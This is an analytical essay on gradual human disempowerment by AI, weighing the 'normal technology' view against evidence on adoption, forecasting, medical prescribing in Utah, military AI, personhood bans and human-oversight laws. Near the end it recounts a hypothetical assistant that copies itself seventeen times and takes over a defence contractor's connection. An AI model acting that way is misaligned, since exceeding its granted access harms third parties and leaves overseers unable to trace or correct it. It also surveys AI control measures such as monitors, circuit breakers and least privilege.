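Slow adoption can also slow the technology's development. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades, because developers could not safely put many cars on the road until the previous version had proved reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to resemble driving, because much of what an organisation knows isn't written down and AI would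 have to learn it on the job, one sector at a time. *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman's analysis of their essay, asks, "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" Much of the slow timeline depends on AI needing this workplace experience. If AI could learn most jobs from simulations and written records, its progress would no longer depend on workplaces adopting it first.

### Capability, power and control

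The essay also separates capability from power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but tools and knowledge have made them far more powerful. People who fear superintelligence expect growing capability to give AI systems power, and expect that power to end human control, so they try to make sure that powerful systems have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather let capability grow and keep it from giving AI systems power.

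Narayanan and Kapoor take their control methods from ordinary engineering. Auditors test a system before and during use, monitors call in a person when something looks wrong, and circuit breakers halt it automatically. Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, much as factory work shifted from manual labour to running machines. They think the market will drive most of this, because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. In the restatement they add that many limits on AI are external, such as the wait for a building permit, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

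The restatement treats these as two arguments that a reader can accept or reject separately. The economic argument is that better AI won't remove the barriers to adoption. It bears on premise 2, that competition drives delegation. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that doing so isn't especially hard. It concerns what happens once people have delegated.

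On premise 2, Narayanan and Kapoor describe competition in almost the same way as proponents of gradual disempowerment. They reject having a person approve every AI decision because it wastes much of the benefit of automation. Either the person becomes a rubber stamp or the company loses business to a less careful rival. But they think lighter checks can survive this pressure, especially if regulation supports them. Competition also made companies careless about safety in mining, meatpacking and steamboats, until regulators made them bear the cost of accidents.

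"AI as Normal Technology" also discusses social media, where regulators acted slowly and market forces didn't protect the public. It explains the contrast with vehicle safety partly by how easily harms can be traced. It is fairly easy to trace a crash to a faulty vehicle, and very hard to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm. Gradual disempowerment would be much more like social media, because no single act of delegation leaves an identifiable victim. The essay's best historical evidence therefore comes from harms that are easier to trace than gradual disempowerment would be.

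### How fast is adoption in 2026?

The 2025 essay drew its main figure from an August 2024 survey, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. More than a billion people worldwide now use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to counting users instead of measuring how long people use AI and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day.

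That example also gives a reason to doubt that adoption will stay slow. The restatement itself reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, even though users hadn't learned anything or changed their habits. The barrier had looked like slow human behaviour, but it was a menu, and the developer removed that barrier with one product release. Some barriers do consist of laws and organisations, but no one could tell from the low figure which kind this was.

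AI capability has grown very quickly. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models' "time horizon" on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, because they wrote in 2025 that effects would be slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, and that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. Their position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about adoption can test the economic argument.

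AI adoption in software has been much faster than electrification was. Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at its developer, Anthropic, in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic is an extreme case, because it makes the tool and its staff know how to use it. Code is also unusually easy to test. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan acknowledges that the change has reached his own field first. He says he and Kapoor had been advising lawyers and journalists on how to adapt when software engineers and AI researchers began to face the same question.

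Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing it line by line, as the essay predicted. But the figures also suggest that this review can become superficial. If an engineer used to write 200 lines a day, at 45 times that rate she would be responsible for 9,000. To read them all in an eight-hour day, she would have to read about 19 lines a minute. She can run tests, read samples or have another AI check the code, which may catch most errors, but she then knows the code mainly through the output of other software.

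Science fits the normal-technology view better. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science*. The scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly argued that in offices, AI tends to speed up steps that weren't causing the delay.

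A bottleneck limits how fast AI can change things, but it preserves people's influence only if it consists of people. If an experiment takes three weeks because cells grow slowly, the delay gives nobody leverage. If the delay is instead due to only two technicians being able to run the experiment, they do have leverage, and their employer has a good reason to automate their work next.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want to remove many bottlenecks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces a research organisation, STABL, that will study what holds back AI's effects and how to reform institutions. The paper criticises people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI, and asks whether simulations could replace some of the slow testing of new drugs. These reforms may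 all be good, but if they succeed, adoption will speed up, and a skeptic who was counting on decades of friction will have less of it. The three researchers would probably answer that institutions protect people better by working well than by being slow, which is reasonable but is a different argument from the one about speed.

### Two predictions that could fail

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance makes some mistakes unavoidable, and that trained people already make few of the avoidable ones.

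The forecasting platform Metaculus has come closest to a direct test, with tournaments that compare a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
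|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead last summer was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, but the group took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots matters a lot, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

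Other evidence points the same way. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on its benchmark. The institute had earlier projected parity for mid-2027. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. The blogger Scott Alexander met a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). Such stories are weaker evidence than the tournaments, because founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about them.

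So far AI has only matched the professionals, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that it wouldn't pull clearly ahead. If they are right about irreducible error, the bots should level off at about the professionals' score. The small change between spring and summer is consistent with that, but equally consistent with a temporary pause. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives reasons to expect further gains, since a language model can absorb material on thousands of topics and revise its forecasts as soon as news arrives. The next few seasons should help show whether the bots have levelled off.

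But for gradual disempowerment, Premise 1 requires only that AI do the work about as well as people at a lower cost. A ministry that can get equally good forecasts from cheaper software has little reason to keep ten professionals, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no forecaster could do much better.

The forecast that AI won't be better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests has barely been tested. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a long critique of the essay, cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to experiments of this kind. They also dismissed one in which participants could lose at most a £20 bonus that went to charity. The critique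 also mentions suicides linked to chatbots. Those are terrible cases of people acting against their own interests, but they don't show that AI is better at causing such acts than a person would be.

### Does a person with AI always beat AI alone?

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. It compares the claim to one Garry Kasparov made about chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted "centaur" teams of a person and a computer, and until at least 2017 he maintained that they could beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to the critique, the person had stopped adding anything by about 2013.

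The essay already accepts that in chess, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. It attributes this to speed, which most work doesn't require. The critic replies that speed wasn't what held people back in predicting protein shapes, where accuracy stalled at about 40% until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Speed isn't the main obstacle to proving theorems either, and AI now solves important open problems in mathematics.

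Replying to similar criticism from Alexander, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that they don't think of human ability as biological. In their view, better tools raise it, and AI is one of those tools. That is a sensible way to describe what people can achieve, but it is less useful for judging their influence. For example, a chess player who accepts every move a computer suggests has become extremely good at chess, but the only decision she still makes is whether to play.

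Alexander also doubts that caution slows adoption as much as the essay claims. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he describes how an untested update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it to settle questions of fact. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish making a system available from changing how an organisation works, and asking Grok a question is very different from letting it run a hospital. Still, they expect visible failures to keep badly behaved systems out of use, and this one kept Grok out of use only briefly.

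### Denial or delay?

The essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's. "What comes after it? We do not know," Narayanan and Kapoor write. They compare themselves to observers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but couldn't have predicted computers. When critics ask what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios make sense only to people who already accept the superintelligence view.

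Proponents of the normal-technology view are right that nobody can describe the technology of 2045 in detail. They can also cite Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of very rapid progress. In 2021 he forecast the technology of the following years remarkably well but its social effects badly. But asking about disempowerment requires much less detail. An observer in 1800 could have asked whether people who owned no land would ever get a say in government, and what would make that more likely, without being able to foresee the computer.

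In a joint statement in Asterisk Magazine, proponents of the normal-technology view and the *AI 2027* team broadly agree that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until then, people who lose one task to AI can probably move to another. Strong AGI is close to what premise 1 describes, so much of the normal-technology view covers a period in which gradual disempowerment could begin but would be far from complete.

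Narayanan has become more explicit about this limit. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their reasoning held even if AI began improving its own capabilities, though they acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In his 2026 keynote, he defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself, which he doesn't think is close. He also doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues report that when AI agents attempted open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

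A gradual path to AGI would raise the same problem. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reads Narayanan as expecting continuous progress over several decades to AGI or something very like it. It points out that people moved to brain work when machines replaced muscle, and asks what they will do when machines replace brain work too. If the economic argument is right and AI takes as long to spread as electricity did, the answer might not matter much until the 2060s. That delay would be very valuable, particularly if people used it to correct mistakes, but it gives no reason to think premise 2 would stay false.

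The safety argument, that people can keep control of AI, doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment. Audits, monitors and circuit breakers only stop a system from doing what its operator doesn't want, and gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on misalignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing percentage of human jobs will involve directing and checking AI, but that percentage could grow even as the total number of jobs shrinks. They also expect the market to keep people in these roles because poorly controlled AI makes errors. However, the market will pay for whichever checker catches errors most cheaply, and that may be another AI. Their own list of promising methods includes AI systems that judge or oversee other AI systems. There is also a discouraging precedent for relying on people to specify what they want. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes an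 influential 2013 study of automation, which assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules. Deep learning overturned that assumption within a decade. Somebody will still have to say what the work is for, but that may take very few people.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to discussing gradual disempowerment in a passage on risks from the ordinary use of AI. They list inequality, concentration of power, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding, and argue that these matter more than runaway machines if AI is a normal technology. They think such risks are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, and they expect societies to recover from these harms if they strengthen their institutions. Proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument would recognise most of the list, but they expect the harms to weaken the institutions needed for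 recovery.

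## In high-stakes fields, do rules keep pace with delegation?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm, partly because regulation enforces caution there. They cite the European Union's AI Act and the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which supervises medical devices. They add that governments can regulate new dangerous uses as they appear. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, regulators introduced curbs on trading. If that pattern holds, people in medicine, law, public administration and defence will hand decisions to AI slowly enough for governments to set rules first.

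### Two speeds

Suppose AI makes a share p of the decisions in some field, and the odds p/(1 − p) grow at a constant rate r. This produces the S-shaped curve that many technologies have followed. At 5% the odds are 1 to 19, and at 50% they are even, so going from 5% to 50% takes

t = ln(19) / r ≈ 2.94 / r years.

The AI Act gives a rough idea of how long a major law takes. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. About 5.3 years later, in August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

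| Growth rate r | Years from 5% to 50% | AI's share 5.3 years after reaching 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 5.9 | 43% |
| 1.0 a year | 2.9 | 91% |

At the slower rate, a law proposed when AI made 5% of the decisions would take effect shortly before AI made half of them. At the faster rate, it would take effect when people made fewer than one in ten. Proposing the law when AI made 1% of the decisions would give lawmakers 3.3 more years at the slower rate but only 1.7 at the faster one. At the faster rate, AI would still reach half of the decisions about eight months before the law took effect.

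These growth rates are only illustrations, and the AI Act is an imperfect measure. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, so those rules took less than 5.3 years. Rules for specific high-risk uses, including some in courts and welfare offices, are taking longer. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them, to December 2027 at the latest.

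The two speeds are also often linked, though the example treats them as independent. Where the law reserves a decision for a licensed person, AI's share of those decisions stays near zero until a government changes or waives the law. In medicine, therefore, AI's share depends a lot on how quickly governments give permission.

### Prescribing in Utah

American laws have limited prescribing to licensed professionals for more than a century. In January 2026 Utah waived these laws for Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, as Perrone reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The chatbot asks patients about their medical history, checks a national pharmacy database, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor. Utah officials granted the waiver under a "regulatory sandbox", which lets them suspend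 laws for a company for one to three years.

Utah has since approved other pilots, including one by Legion Health for psychiatric drugs. In October, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne, and said this was a first in the United States. Doctors check less of the AI's work as each pilot goes on. The table draws on accounts by Healthesystems, the Utah Department of Commerce and ABC News in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

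| Pilot | Task given to AI | Doctors check before the pharmacy gets it | Doctors check afterwards | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewing common drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion | Renewing some psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample |
| Nolla | First prescriptions for acne | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 10% each month |

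The companies must meet set targets before each reduction in oversight. Legion's AI must agree with doctors more than 98% of the time in the first stage and more than 99% in the next. Nolla needs 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These tests can catch a bad system, but they are too small to show that a system is very safe. If none of 600 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200, at the usual 95% confidence level.

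Doctronic's early results are decent. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and in 97% of cases at least one of two doctors did. Even the 97% figure would miss Legion's threshold, if the two pilots count agreement in the same way. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Those doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and one of the company's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. Utah has begun an independent review.

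The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which normally decides who may practise medicine, wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and asked the state to suspend it immediately. Officials kept it running but, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation, removed a drug, clarified who was liable and brought in outside checks on the data. They also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. One long-term option in the presentation is to license AI much as states license physicians, after a "digital residency". By October, four pilots were under way and two large health systems had signed on, as Bruce reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

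A skeptic can fairly cite Utah as a place where rules keep pace with the technology. The waivers expire, each stage has a test, and officials responded to complaints within months. Use is also small. In August, seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in its first phase, which covers 250 patients. Patients may gain a great deal too, since Nolla charges $4.99 a month and requires no visit to a dermatologist.

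But Utah is weaker evidence that rules preserve people's leverage. Doctors can't withhold a signature that the state no longer requires, and AI in Utah went from renewing prescriptions to issuing new ones in only nine months. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy quoted by Stanford Law School in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, has seen people elsewhere approve one use of AI in healthcare and soon end up with far more of it than they had in mind.

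Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a federal bill that would let AI prescribe if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. Many of the state bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the AI software company Palantir. Kulveit and colleagues predicted this kind of lobbying. The institute says resistance comes mainly from health workers who fear for their incomes. Both groups have money at stake, so their motives don't show which of them is right about what is good for patients.

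### Courts and public agencies

For courts and welfare agencies, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a list of about 50 uses of algorithms that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as who will commit a crime, or what will happen to them, such as which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems use decades-old statistical methods, typically a regression (a weighted sum) on a few hand-picked facts about the person. The list included no modern language models, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's spread in these fields lags decades behind its invention.

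That is good evidence about the age of the technology but weaker evidence about delegation. A child-protection worker who investigates whichever families get the highest scores has delegated the choice of families, even if a clerk could calculate the scores by hand. Staff at an agency that works this way are already used to acting on a number, so the agency could switch to a language model without much reorganising, and the slow part of the change may already be over.

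Courts have set some limits. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing but not to let it determine the sentence. Judges can therefore always overrule the software, although such a rule doesn't show how often they do. The ruling took far less time than the AI Act because the court applied existing constitutional rights instead of waiting for a legislature. However, a court can rule only after somebody has been sentenced and appealed.

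### Who may limit the Pentagon?

An army has a stronger reason than a hospital to adopt AI quickly, because its rivals may do so first. It can also classify its work, so outsiders can't easily measure how much it delegates to AI. The best recent evidence is therefore about who is allowed to set limits on military AI.

Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills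 Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A month before that ruling, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

None of this shows that the Pentagon has handed decisions about killing to machines. An elected government also has a respectable reason to reject a supplier's conditions, since few people would want a private company to decide how their army may fight. Some skeptics could even call this explicit control. But the government turned down outside limits without accepting equivalent ones from anyone else. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though the department wrote that rule itself and can rewrite it. In Utah, a company needed a waiver before AI could prescribe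 anything, whereas generals who want to delegate more face no default ban unless Congress or a treaty creates one.

### A model withdrawn within days

The same government has shown that it can restrict AI quickly when it wants to. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

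The Commerce Department could act within days because export-control law already existed and it had only one company to deal with. A new licensing system would have taken much longer. President Trump's executive order on advanced AI that June called only for a voluntary framework. A commentator in Just Security argues that the order couldn't lawfully have required licensing without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would have blocked any attempt.

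The administration has since moved partway towards licensing without a new law. It reportedly completed its framework in early August but didn't publish it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress calls the result voluntary "in name only".

The withdrawal was fast, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises it as arbitrary. Officials apparently acted on a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, and had no formal test or agreed threshold for danger. Because the government was already in conflict with Anthropic, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was protecting the public or punishing a company it disliked. A published threshold would help, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns against basing it on the amount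 of computing used to train a model, since developers can add abilities after training without exceeding the threshold.

The episode refutes the idea that governments are always too slow for AI. It is weaker evidence that they can manage gradual disempowerment, because officials were reacting to a security scare about particular products. If a ministry has stopped training people to do a job, it will look for another model when one is withdrawn. Some of the alternatives are also hard to withdraw because anyone can download and run them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out these open models, including leading Chinese ones. Transformer says the order disrupted customers everywhere, but they had been using Fable 5 for only three days. The same order would be much harder to give once hospitals relied on the model to issue prescriptions.

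### Does caution survive when AI does better?

Doctors have had good reasons to distrust AI tools' impressive test results. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool was relying partly on doctors who had already spotted the disease. This caution should last until there is better evidence.

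Breast screening now has that evidence. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard method or to one in which an AI system decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and highlighted suspicious areas. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports the January 2026 results. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' workload.

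Jessie Gommers, who led the analysis, said the study doesn't support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. A Spanish trial published later let AI clear low-risk scans without a human reading them. According to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer, workload fell by 63.6% and cancers detected rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But doctors called back 14.8% more women for further tests, so the method failed the trial's standard for recalls. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read only about a third of the scans, and that the proportion of recalled women who had cancer held steady.

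Everyday practice is well behind these trials. In March 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reported that screening programmes had not widely adopted modern AI. One good reason is that accuracy varies from place to place. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies published up to 2025 and found that AI working alone scored about 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A new programme could see anything from 0.73 to 0.96, so it would have to test the system on its own patients first. The review supported using AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. Caution has slowed delegation in this field, but screening is still moving towards it. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, already takes the Swedish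 results as confirming that AI-supported reading has a role in future screening.

General diagnosis is at an earlier stage. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases. On very hard published cases, the AI was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. Specialists would normally handle the hardest cases, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to real patients. Hospitals can reasonably wait for Microsoft's planned study in a real hospital.

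If that study confirmed even half of the 33-point gap on emergency cases, fear of lawsuits would start to push hospitals toward delegating to AI. Hospitals now hold back partly because they worry about being sued if AI makes a mistake. Mello says the courts haven't yet worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has asked them to. But once AI is clearly better, a patient could sue a hospital for not using it.

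There may never be a test this clear in law or public administration. A cancer that a radiologist misses usually shows up later, but nobody can check a legal strategy or a custody decision against a known right answer. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is weak evidence of its ability to practise law, because the work where AI would change the profession most, such as preparing court filings, is also the hardest to evaluate. That difficulty could keep people in these jobs long after AI has become better at them. It could also let a ministry under pressure to cut costs replace its staff before anyone has shown that AI decides as well as they do.

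## Does requiring a human in charge keep humans in charge?

A government can let AI do most of a ministry's work and still require a person to own the system, sign its decisions and answer for its mistakes. Some skeptics expect these legal requirements to slow delegation to AI, and to preserve explicit human control where delegation still happens.

Most of these rules rest on legal personhood, the ability to bear legal rights and duties. A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies can do all of these things, as *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* explains, though they can't vote. An AI system has none of these abilities. If it trades shares, the shares and any losses belong to the person or human-run body it trades for. That person or body is the AI's human principal and is legally responsible for it. The argument for denying AI systems personhood is that some human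 principal must then own whatever they hold and answer for whatever they do.

### Bans on AI personhood

Since 2022, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills that deny AI personhood, declare that AI isn't conscious, or contain related provisions. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed such bills. Tennessee's law of April 2026 excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the word "person" in state code. It passed the House 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6, according to FastDemocracy. Its sponsors complained that companies had appointed robots as chief executives and that candidates had tried to run AI systems for public office (Tennessee House GOP, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

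Other legislators care mostly about blame. An Ohio bill would in effect outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence, according to the Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). A Kentucky legislator wants to stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal charges, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

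These laws change little for now, because AI had no legal personhood before them. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds that courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, and that a ban doesn't settle which of them should pay. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises the bans because none of them expires or provides for scientific review. The lack of an expiry date might appeal to anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, since a future lobby for AI ownership would have to win a repeal instead of waiting for the bans to lapse. But the lopsided votes are weak evidence that the bans would survive such a lobby, because few businesses yet stand to make money from AI that owns property.

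### Laws that require a person

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, whereas a ban on AI ownership doesn't oblige anyone to watch what an AI does. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. If a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But national or EU law can waive the two-person check for police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

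None of these duties applies yet. In 2026 EU legislators postponed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), one reason was that the standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already goes further in one respect, because it prohibits, with some exceptions, purely automated decisions that significantly affect a person. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency makes such a decision itself if lenders rely heavily on its score, as IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* explains. In 2025 Austria's regulator applied the article to an energy supplier that had confirmed a customer's application and then rejected it within about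 a minute. The regulator reconstructed the process and found that no human was involved, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

Companies can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who approves everything. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, which analyses decisions by courts and regulators, concludes that human review doesn't count if the reviewer lacks criteria for judging the output or authority to depart from it. That is a much better test of control than whether a person signed, but it may not last. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), a paper by the campaign group EDRi, objects that a pending EU proposal would abandon the article's current structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that by July EU governments had postponed a vote on the proposal because they disagreed about its content.

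American rules of this kind mostly reserve particular jobs for humans. Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that California's governor signed laws in September that bar employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers, and bar lawyers from handing core work such as drafting briefs to AI. The rule for lawyers is stronger because it reserves the work itself. Under the employment rule, a manager who approves every dismissal the software recommends could argue that the company didn't rely *solely* on AI.

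### Companies that AI runs

An obvious way around a ban on AI ownership is to use a company. Software can't own a warehouse in Tennessee, but it might run a company that does. Delaware closes part of this gap by requiring a corporation's directors to be human, but other kinds of company have looser rules. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that many states let the owners of a limited liability company stay undisclosed. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise "decentralized autonomous organizations", which their members can govern through an algorithm. Tennessee does this even though it denies that an algorithm is a person. Somebody still has to set up such a company, but someone it harms might never find out who did.

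Arbel and colleagues would rather have AI-run companies operate openly. They imagine a man who asks his AI assistant to speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to his door, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one was responsible.

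Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Humans would have to own it and disclose their ownership, but AI systems would manage it. The managing AI would hold a cryptographic key and could issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as a right to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything signed with a valid permission as the A-corp's own act, so an injured person could trace the act to a human owner.

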